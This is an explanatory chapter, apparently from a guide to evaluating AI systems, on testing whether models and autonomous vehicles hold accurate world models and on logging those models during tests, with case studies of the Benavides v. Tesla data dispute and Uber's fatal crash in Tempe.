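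In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in solar systems it had never seen. Johannes Kepler had also predicted orbits accurately, using geometric patterns, before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of force. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned patterns like Kepler's or a law like Newton's.

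Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces for orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. It followed a different wrong law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

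Part of this comparison seems unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass. The transformer received only positions, so it may have had no good way to infer the masses that the comparison model was given. That could explain errors in the size of the force across many solar systems. It is a less convincing explanation for the failure in our own solar system, where the examples of true forces came from the same orbits.

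A network's design also affects what it learns. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, whose network had Newton's laws of motion built in and did recover the law of gravitation. A failed inductive bias probe shows that a network does not readily use the state when it learns something new, which is a problem for anyone who plans to adapt it, but the network may still hold information about the state. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns also had similar internal signals, yet the map was accurate. Beckmann and colleagues found that this grouping protected the network, because a taxi that mistook one such intersection for another could still make a legal turn.

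### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an evaluator can reconstruct a model of its world from its choices alone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for worlds with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities of moving between states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

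The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent. Its *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal in the range, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. An agent with δ = 0 can still fail often if the goals are hard. The *depth* *n* of a goal is the number of steps the agent must complete in order. For example, going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher is a goal of depth 2.

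Suppose an evaluator wants to know how likely a robot's model makes it that a sticky door will open when pushed. Call this probability *p*. The evaluator offers the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Turn left first, then push the door on 25 separate visits and have it open at most *k* times.
- Turn right first, then push the door on 25 separate visits and have it open more than *k* times.

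The robot cannot control whether the door opens, so its only real choice is which way to turn first. A competent robot picks the side with the better odds. When *k* is 0, it will normally turn right, since the door will probably open at least once. As the evaluator raises *k*, the robot eventually switches to turning left. The switch comes near the median number of openings, which is close to 25*p*, so the evaluator estimates *p* by dividing the value of *k* at the switch by 25. The evaluator needs to see only the first turn, so the robot never has to push the door.

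Richens and colleagues proved that the error of such an estimate is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each visit takes two steps, one to reach and push the door and one for the outcome, and the first turn adds one more, so 25 visits make a goal of depth 2 × 25 + 1 = 51. If *p* is 0.5 and the failure rate is zero, the bound is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = √0.01 = 0.1, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The bound is conservative. In this example, a perfect robot would switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

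Halving the bound to 0.05 requires goals of depth 201. At depth 51, a failure rate of 50 per cent raises the bound only from 0.1 to 0.14, so even a rather unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long goals. The theorem is much less informative about rare events, which are often the ones a safety evaluator cares about most. If the door opens once in 100 pushes, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating the event as impossible.

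An evaluator cannot get this information from agents that pursue only immediate goals. If the goal is to have the door open at the next moment, the robot only has to pick the action more likely to open it. It will push if pushing works 90 per cent of the time and pulling 20 per cent, but also if the figures are 3 and 2 per cent. Pushing would be optimal even if both actions worked equally well, with any probability from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues used this last case to prove that the choices of such an agent do not rule out any value for any single probability.

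They tested a simplified version of the method on a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. For goals at a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average. Because the agents planned with an explicit model of the world, the experiment shows that an evaluator can recover a model that is there, but not whether agents without an explicit model learn one in practice.

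The method would require a very large number of questions in a much larger world. This small world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For each combination, the evaluator can find the switching point among 25 thresholds in about five questions by halving the range each time, which makes about 10,000 questions in total. A world with a million states and five actions has five trillion combinations.

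### Randomness and partial observation

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. If an agent chooses at random, the evaluator must find out which first action it takes more often. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing about its world model.

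The extension to partial observation is surprising, because the agent may be unable to tell where it is. It works because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it, so it can achieve the goal without knowing that it has done so. It only needs to get the first choice right, and that choice depends on the odds. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

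Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The evaluator can offer a choice between the door opening *r* times in a row, which has probability *p*ʳ, and the door staying shut *s* times in a row, which has probability (1 − *p*)ˢ. Suppose a perfect agent prefers the door staying shut four times in a row to it opening once, but prefers it opening once to it staying shut five times in a row. Then *p* is at most (1 − *p*)⁴ and at least (1 − *p*)⁵, so it is between about 0.245 and 0.276. The error also shrinks faster with depth than in the original theorem.

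### Can capable models have incoherent maps?

The theorem is compatible with the taxi experiment because the two results concern different ranges of goals. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent must contain an accurate model of its world, but the shortest-path networks found excellent routes with very poor maps.

The taxi networks could only be instructed to reach a destination. This is a goal of depth one, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. Predicting a legal next turn is even less demanding, and resembles the immediate goals from which nothing can be learned about a world model. The theorem would apply to a driver who could also follow any sequence of stops and turns, such as "go to the market, then take the next street north, then return to the station". Streets do not change at random, so each turn leads to a given intersection with probability 0 or 1.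 The error bound is zero for these probabilities, so such a driver would have to contain the exact street map.

Detours show the same thing in practice. A network has to find its way from places that its own routes would never pass through, and the shortest-path networks could not do this. The random-walk network, which was trained on far more varied routes, did much better and turned out to have a good map.

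The theorem shows that broad competence implies a good model, but an evaluator can't infer a bad model from poor performance, since an agent may plan badly with an accurate one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and the random-walk network is a similar case, since it had a good map but lost track of its position. The theorem also does not show whether the agent uses the model that an evaluator extracts from it.

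An evaluator should therefore be wary of the claim that a capable system must have a good world model. Support for that claim depends on the range of goals the system has been shown to achieve. Moderate success on tasks that combine the same facts in many ways is stronger evidence than a high score on a thousand tasks of one kind.

### Designing detour and changed-goal tests

For a warehouse robot, a test could go as follows:

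1. Choose a part of the world with known rules. Draw up a map of the aisles, doors and one-way sections, independently of the robot's own map, and list what else affects where it can go, such as its load.
2. Prepare pairs of routes that end in the same state, and pairs that end in different states with the same legal next moves. For the second kind, use the true map to find continuations that separate the two states.
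3. Run both tests, and report the results by length of continuation. If the same-state score is high for short continuations and falls for long ones, the robot may know where it is at first and lose its place later.
4. Force detours at several rates, such as 1, 10, 50 and 75 per cent of moves. Use both random legal moves and the ones the robot rates lowest, if it gives ratings. Check with an ordinary route planner that the goal stays within reach.
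5. For each failure, record how far the robot had travelled and how far it still had to go. Compare these figures with its training or normal use. Failures that occur only on unusually long journeys need a different response from failures after one blocked aisle.
6. Change the goal. Give the robot a new destination halfway, ask it to visit several places in order, and offer either-or goals where its first move shows which it prefers. If the system can learn, train a copy on a small new task that depends on the same facts, such as predicting which shelves a closed door will cut off.
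7. Include simple comparisons, such as a program that picks legal moves at random and, for learning tasks, an untrained network. If these score nearly as well as the robot, the test is too easy or measures the wrong thing.

In the same-state test, the evaluator has to restore the system before each continuation, which is hard with a physical robot. Detour tests don't require this, so they are easier to run on a warehouse floor.

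### When the true state is unknown

All the same-state and different-state results above come from worlds whose rules the researchers knew completely. Vafa and colleagues call this the main limitation of their 2024 tests. They expect the ideas to carry over to richer settings but have not shown that they do.

The difficulty is deciding when two states are the same. Suppose a driverless car arrives at a junction where a parked van blocks part of the view. On one approach the car detected a cyclist riding behind the van, and on another it detected nobody. The scene at the junction looks identical both times, but the car should slow down only if it detected the cyclist. An evaluator who defines the state by what is visible now would count this correct use of memory as an error. The opposite mistake is to define the state so finely that no two histories match, which leaves nothing to compare.

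Extraction from choices has the same weakness. Cifuentes's result holds when the evaluator states the goals in terms of the true state of the world, such as whether the door is really open. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the evaluator may not be able to recover the true probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, its best choices do not depend on the probabilities.

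A simulator or test track avoids part of the problem, because the evaluator sets the state and can put a cyclist behind the van or leave the space empty. The results then apply only to the differences the evaluator thought to include. On a public road, the evaluator can still close a street and see whether the car arrives, without needing a complete description of the state. But if the car fails to arrive, its behaviour alone may not show whether its map was wrong or it had lost its place. Beckmann and colleagues had to look inside the taxi network to settle that question.

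## Recording the world model while the system runs

A driverless car that keeps its world model in a database can copy the database to a disk as it drives, so an evaluator does not have to infer the contents from the car's detours. US defence testers use the term *cognitive instrumentation* for recording a system's perception, reasoning and planning as it runs.

The Department of Defense calls cognitive instrumentation an "emerging solution" in its 2025 guidebook. Engineers build tools into the system that record its sensor readings, its internal representation of the environment and the steps that led to each decision. Other software displays the internal state and highlights where the system was uncertain. Testers can also alter the scene and see how the internal state changes.

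Testers record the world model mainly to find out why a system behaved as it did. According to the guidebook, the recordings let them distinguish coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. But the recordings may not be enough to tell an inadequate algorithm from insufficient training data, because both can produce the same wrong label. Engineers may have to retrain the system to find out which caused it.

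The guidebook also lists drawbacks. Recording tools make the test more complex and need specialised engineering, the volume of data can overwhelm analysts, and the recordings may still not make an AI component understandable. It says that "resources are lacking" for cognitive instrumentation and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI, a related field that tries to make AI models' outputs understandable to people. The guidebook does not specify data fields, recording rates or a file format, so evaluators have to define these themselves.

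### What to put in the log

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. A useful log of that moment might contain the following, with invented values:

| Entry | Example | What a correct entry rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Front camera frame 48,211; radar returns | A dead, blocked or badly aimed sensor |
| Object list with uncertainty | Pedestrian 81%, cyclist 14%; 30 m ahead, give or take 0.6 m | A missed, mislabelled or misplaced pedestrian |
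| Predicted paths | Steps into lane 70%; waits at kerb 30% | A bad forecast |
| Options considered | Brake, cost 4.1; keep speed, 9.7; swerve, 12.0 | A planner that never considered braking or scored it badly |
| Chosen action | Brake command sent; brake pressure measured | A lost command or faulty brakes |
| Active settings | Automatic braking on; computer in control | A disabled function or a human override |
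| Shared clock | Times of capture, detection and command, to 1 ms | A correct decision that came too late |

The evaluator still needs ground truth to judge whether an entry is correct.

The uncertainty figures matter because a label alone doesn't show how close the system came to choosing another. Uber's test car in Tempe kept a history of its labels, which let investigators see them change as the pedestrian crossed. The log should also include objects that the system considered and rejected. If a warehouse robot accepts a person only at 60 per cent confidence or higher, someone it rates at 58 per cent is left off its object list. A log of that list alone would look the same if the robot had not detected the person at all. Evaluators need to tell these cases apart because lowering a threshold is a much smaller repair than retraining a detector.

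Several computers may write to the log, and their clocks can differ. Suppose the car detects the pedestrian and sends the brake command 100 milliseconds later. If the camera computer's clock is 200 milliseconds slow, the log shows a delay of 300 milliseconds, and an evaluator might conclude that the planner reacted slowly. If that clock is 200 milliseconds fast, the car appears to brake before it detects the pedestrian. Either error also shifts the pedestrian's apparent distance by 3 metres, five times the uncertainty in the object list.

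The log should record whatever the testers do to the system, with timestamps from the same clock. The Department of Defense recommends a test interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override controls, and that also logs the cognitive instrumentation data. Without a record of each intervention, someone reading the log later could mistake an injected fault for a real one. The recorder should also number its entries so that a gap in the numbers reveals lost data. Otherwise, if a pedestrian is missing from the log, a reader might not know whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or the disk was too slow to save the detection.

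### A storage budget

The world model takes up far less space than the sensor data behind it. Suppose the car tracks 200 objects, describes each in 100 bytes and updates the list ten times a second:

200 × 100 × 10 = 200,000 bytes per second, or 0.72 GB an hour

Suppose it also has eight colour cameras, each producing 30 two-megapixel frames a second. With three bytes per pixel, one for each colour, the uncompressed video needs:

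8 × 2,000,000 × 3 × 30 = 1.44 billion bytes per second, or about 5.2 TB an hour

The video is 7,200 times the size of the object list. Forecasts and plans take up more space than the list. Three predicted paths for each object, with 50 points per path and eight bytes per point, add 8.6 GB an hour at the same update rate. A hundred candidate routes for the car, stored in the same format, add 1.4 GB. The world-model log totals about 10.8 GB an hour. A 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer an hour of this log in around 15 minutes, but would need nearly five days to transfer an hour of raw video.

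An evaluator who can keep only one complete record should therefore usually record the world model throughout and save video selectively. Some video is still necessary because the world model's object list can't show what the car failed to detect.

Engineers can shrink the recordings, but some methods alter the frames. Many cameras measure one colour at each pixel, and software fills in the other two. Saving only the original measurements cuts the total to about 1.7 TB an hour and loses nothing, if each measurement takes one byte. With ordinary video compression at a ratio of 50 to 1, the eight cameras would need about 104 GB an hour, but the frames would no longer be identical to those the car's network received. A person watching the video might not notice the difference, yet the network could label a distant pedestrian differently when engineers play the footage back through it. Evaluators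 can check for this by running a sample of frames through the network before and after compression.

Saving the object list less often also loses information. If the car updates its list 30 times a second and the recorder keeps every third version, a label change that lasts only one update will usually be missing from the log. Recording every change, plus a full copy of the list each second, keeps these changes and takes little space when little in the scene is changing.

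### Choosing when to save

Many recorders hold the latest data in a temporary buffer and save it only when something triggers them, such as hard braking, an airbag deploying or a human taking control. If the car in the example saves raw video from 30 seconds before the trigger to 10 seconds after it, it needs a 43 GB buffer for the video before the trigger. Each saved clip takes about 58 GB, so a two-terabyte disk would hold 34 of them.

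Most triggers depend on the car or its driver detecting a problem. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian and passes half a metre away without braking, nothing triggers a recording, and the buffer overwrites the footage of the near miss half a minute later. The log would then contain many hazards that the car detected and reacted to but few that it missed, so a detection rate calculated from those clips would be too high.

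Some triggers should therefore come from outside the system under test, for example from a roadside sensor that measures the distance between car and pedestrian, or from a tester with a button. The recorder should also save clips at random times. One random clip an hour takes up 58 GB and gives the evaluator a sample of ordinary driving. The evaluator can use this sample to estimate how often the car overlooks something, although it will be too small to capture rare misses.

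### When recording changes the behaviour

Writing a log takes processor time, memory and disk access that the system may need for driving. The Department of Defense warns of this in its advice on *runtime assurance*, which means monitoring a system as it operates and intervening if it becomes unsafe. Monitoring usually slows a program, so engineers should keep the overhead small, particularly if the monitor will stay in place after the test.

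A small delay can matter if it makes a calculation miss its deadline. Suppose the car must finish a new plan every 100 milliseconds and normally takes 92. If logging adds 12 milliseconds, the plan arrives late and the car may have to repeat its previous command. At 15 metres per second, it would travel another 1.5 metres on the old plan. Logging tends to add the most work when planning is already slow, because a crowded street gives the car more objects to plan around and more to record.

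Recording can also hide a fault. Some errors occur only when one process finishes just before another, and a slight delay can reverse the order. Detailed logging can cause that delay, so the error may disappear when an engineer turns logging on to find it, much as a display change hid Claude Code's idle-session bug.

An evaluator can check for such effects by making paired runs, alternating between recording on and recording off. The runs without recording leave no internal log, so the measurements have to come from equipment outside the system, such as a high-speed camera or a separate sensor on the brakes.

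Timing is a more sensitive measure than success. Suppose the car stops in time in about 90 per cent of runs and the evaluator makes 200 runs of each kind. The difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an effect of 4 points. If braking time has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds between runs, the standard error of the difference in average braking time is only 2 milliseconds. The evaluator should also compare the slowest responses, since a few can miss their deadlines even when the average is unchanged. The comparison should include the busiest scenes the car will meet, where the load is greatest.

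If recording does alter the behaviour, engineers can leave the recorder on in service, so that people use the same system that the evaluator tested. They can also use separate hardware to copy messages from the vehicle's internal network, although this captures only what the modules send to each other. A third option is to save only the inputs, settings and random seeds, then recalculate the internal state later on another computer. This requires the software to repeat its calculations exactly, including the order in which its processes ran, and many systems are not built to do that.

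### One network from camera to steering

When a single neural network turns images directly into steering and speed, an evaluator can record the exact images the network received, the commands it produced, the settings, and any memory it carries from one frame to the next. There is no object list to copy. If the network calculates probabilities for several possible paths before choosing one, the evaluator should log those too, because they are the nearest equivalent to a list of options.

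Recording all of the network's internal activity is usually impractical. Suppose one layer holds a million values for each frame and each value takes two bytes. At 30 frames a second, that layer alone produces 216 GB an hour, and 40 such layers produce 8.6 TB, more than the raw video from the eight cameras. An evaluator can use less storage by saving the inputs, the carried-over memory and a fingerprint of the network's weights, then recomputing the activity for the few seconds of interest. The evaluator needs access to the same weights and should confirm that the recomputed commands match the logged ones, because different chips can round numbers differently. Interpreting the recomputed activity requires probes and similar tools.

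Developers sometimes add a second output to the network that draws detected objects on a screen. This output is easy to log, but the part of the network that steers may not use the information it shows, so a pedestrian could appear on the screen without influencing the steering. An evaluator can test the connection by altering the input image so that the pedestrian disappears from the screen, then checking whether the steering also changes. A change in steering would not prove the connection, because the altered image may have affected the two outputs separately.

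### What the law requires

Existing recording duties mostly concern events. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system to record when the automation switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or has a serious failure. For some of these events, it must also record the reason, such as a driver's hand on the wheel. The timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres. These records are enough to establish whether the human or the computer was driving, but they do not capture the world model, and a car could comply without saving any of the objects it detected.

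China's mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires timestamped events much like those in the UN rules, and also continuous data for a period around a collision or a serious risk of one. That data includes the car's surroundings and the state of the vehicle, the driving system and the driver. The standard therefore comes closest to capturing a world model, but only for that period. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian and never registers the risk, it may not save the data about its surroundings either.

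The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems in much less detail. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and significant changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where they must include the input that led to a match. A developer could meet the general requirement by logging well-chosen events without recording the system's world model.

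The duty does not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Even then, Article 12 will not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle law, or to systems used only for military purposes. In most cases, an evaluator who wants the world model will therefore have to ask for it in the test agreement.

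Event records are smaller and easier to standardise, and they reveal less about a company's designs and people in the street. These are reasonable grounds for limiting what every vehicle must store permanently, but weaker grounds for limiting what is recorded in a test, which involves a few vehicles for a few weeks.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Recorded data is useful only if the evaluator can get it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal reports that McGee dropped a phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The Tesla struck a parked car and two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car was not fully autonomous, because Autopilot needs human supervision, but it saved the kind of record evaluators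 want.

After a crash, the car's computer packs data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. Electrek (2025), a news site that has strongly criticised Tesla's handling of the case, reports that the file was named after the airbag's deployment and combined sensor video with data from the car's internal network and crash recorder. Tesla can turn such data into an annotated video of what the car was detecting and planning. The car uploaded the file within about three minutes. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

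Lawyers for Angulo and Benavides Leon's family asked for the data from May 2023 onwards. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. Tesla said it had found video from the forward cameras and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot. Its servers index these files under one identifier for the car's computer and another for the trip. Searching by each identifier did not turn up the snapshot, so the company concluded that the car had never sent it.

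In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the complete snapshot and found the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that it had held the data all along, and called its failure to find the file a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately concealing the data. They said somebody had tried to delete the file from the servers, and that Tesla had persuaded a police investigator not to request it. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from a member of Tesla's Autopilot team that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the server copy.

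Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025 that Tesla had been negligent, but found too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the snapshot and refused their request for a default judgment, which would have decided the case against Tesla without a trial.

The recovered data showed that the car detected a parked vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away, while planning a path through the vehicle. At 62 miles per hour, it would have covered those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The car therefore did detect something in its way, though it may have done so late. The data did not settle who was responsible. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued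 that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing among other things that the evidence about the missing data was prejudicial and irrelevant. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla that July, contests the company's liability for a reckless driver and the size of the punitive award, but does not list the missing record among the issues. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

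An outside evaluator could face the same difficulties even if the developer acts in good faith. Philip Koopman, an engineer who was not involved in the case, explains in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a memory card inside the car's computer can hold more data than the company's servers, but in a proprietary format that makes the data very hard to extract. Alan Moore, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the court that switching on a damaged computer to look for data can start automatic processes, including software updates, that endanger the stored files. The hacker who found the snapshot therefore worked from a copy of the computer's memory. Tesla has since tightened access, and the hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that data from a similar crash could not be recovered today.

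Evaluators should practice retrieving a recording before the real test begins. They can stage a harmless event that triggers the recorder, such as an emergency stop in front of a foam dummy, and ask the developer for the file. They should then check that the file opens with their own tools and matches a copy taken directly from the vehicle. If the file takes a month to arrive or nobody can find it, they can still change the arrangements before the real test.

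## Finding which part of the system caused a wrong decision

With a log of the world model and an independent measurement of the scene, an evaluator can trace a wrong decision to a stage. Three comparisons follow the order in which the system works:

1. Compare the logged world model with ground truth. If the car's object list puts a pedestrian 40 metres away when she was really 30 metres away, the fault is in perception or in a sensor, and the raw sensor data should show which.
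2. Compare the system's conclusions with its world model. If the list had her position and speed right but the car predicted that she would stay on the kerb, the fault is in reasoning.
3. Compare the action with the conclusions. If the car predicted a collision and kept its speed, the fault is in selection.

Each stage works from the output of the one before, so a good forecasting method will still give a bad forecast from a wrong position. An evaluator who starts with the action may attribute a camera error to the planner. Later stages may also have faults, so they are worth checking even when an earlier stage was at fault. The evaluator can check whether their output made sense given the wrong input, or rerun them with the right input.

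Some failures cannot be fully fixed. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects targets by their motion. If it misses fast-moving vehicles, it has a fault that engineers can fix. Slow vehicles are harder because wind-blown objects also set off the detector. Raising the detection threshold removes these false alarms but also some real detections, so somebody has to choose a balance. A stationary target may look exactly like its background, and then no design using that sensor will find it. Evaluators diagnosing a failure need to work out which of these cases they are dealing with.

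### Incorrect and incomplete world models

A world model with no incorrect entries will pass the first comparison, but it can still cause a wrong decision if it is incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with a car braking on ice.

Suppose the world model of a car travelling at 15 metres per second has correct entries for the car's speed and for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but no entry for the road surface. The car can stop in about 14 metres on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but needs about 115 metres on ice, with a coefficient of 0.1. The entries are identical in both cases, so a planner that relies only on them cannot brake at the right moment in both. This suggests testing for incompleteness by looking for two situations that produce the same entries but call for different actions.

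Feedback from the wheels may show how much grip the car has, but Sparrow and colleagues doubt that this is enough in all conditions. They suggest that temperature, recent weather or a database of road surfaces could help. The level of detail also matters, since a record that it has been raining for half an hour is more useful than a record that it rained in the past week.

An incorrect entry in the world model usually requires better detection, but if the model lacks a whole kind of entry, the system may need a new sensor. Sparrow and colleagues advise looking for such gaps early in development because adding a sensor late is expensive.

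### The Tempe crash

When Sparrow and colleagues listed the possible causes of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, investigators had not yet published their findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, did so the following year in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental software was driving at about 45 mph with one human operator on board. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's log contained these labels and predictions for her:

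| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
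| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels were perception faults that made the world model incorrect. The car's estimate of the pedestrian's position seems to have been roughly right throughout, since the board used the car's own data to reconstruct where she walked.

The wrong labels did so much harm because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It used those positions, along with the object's type, to predict its path. Without them it had no speed for the object, so it usually treated the object as static. Once a label had lasted for more than one reading, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It never predicted that the woman was crossing the road.

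It is debatable whether the loss of the position history was a fault in the world model or in reasoning. The NTSB describes the history as "unavailable" in one place and says in another that the system "no longer considered" it. If the software deleted the positions, the world model was incomplete, but if it kept them and the path predictor ignored them, the fault was in reasoning. An engineer would look in a different module to fix each fault.

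The path predictor also had a clearer fault. It never assigned the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, so labeling her correctly would not have given her that goal. It could still have extrapolated her path from her movement, but only if the system had kept labeling her a pedestrian. Uber should have foreseen this case, because its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

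At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to steer to the right of her. The selection stage had chosen a sensible way round a static object partly in the lane, but its input was wrong, because she was walking to the right.

The software correctly determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but the car still did not brake hard. Uber had designed this selection fault into the system. The company defined an emergency as a situation needing deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to allow time for it to check for a false alarm or for the operator to take over. If the car could no longer avoid the crash within those limits when the second ended, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but did not brake hard to make the impact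 less severe. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each fault mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking then, within its original limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph, because its braking force could build up only slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even under the original limits. A correct path prediction at that moment would have been enough to prevent the crash, so the faults in labelling and prediction mattered more than the suppressed braking.

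The board's probable cause lies outside all three stages. The operator failed to watch the road because of a personal phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and failing to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, with ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under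 10 mph in the other three. The board found that the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash.

Several of the explanations that Sparrow and colleagues had offered as alternatives were therefore true at once. The car misidentified the pedestrian, mispredicted her path and, at the end, left a human to handle the emergency. The suppressed braking was a trade-off against false alarms, like the threshold on the Doppler radar, but discarding an object's history looks more like a mistake.

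### Replaying the crash with new software

To check a suspected fault, engineers can use *replay*, which means running recorded sensor data through the software again. They first confirm that the original software reproduces the original log. Then they change one part and see whether the decision changes.

At the board's request, Uber used a September 2018 version of its software to examine what its later changes would have done in Tempe. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, calls this a simulation "of the sensor data from the crash". Uber reported that the new software correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

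The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, no longer suppressed braking and let braking force build up faster. It also included other changes, so a single run cannot show which change made the difference. Testing every combination of these four changes would take only 16 runs. The runs might show that either of two changes would have been enough alone, or that both were needed.

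The technical document covers only the braking. The board's final report adds that the new software would have prevented the crash, which a recording cannot establish. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² is 3.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 14 metres behind after two. Once braking starts, the recording therefore shows the road from places where the car would not have been. It cannot show whether the software would have kept the right label as the view changed, or whether the woman would have hurried or stopped when she saw the car slow down. The car would have had more than 4 seconds to brake, so the board's conclusion is very probably right, but it depends on a calculation of how the car and the pedestrian would have moved.

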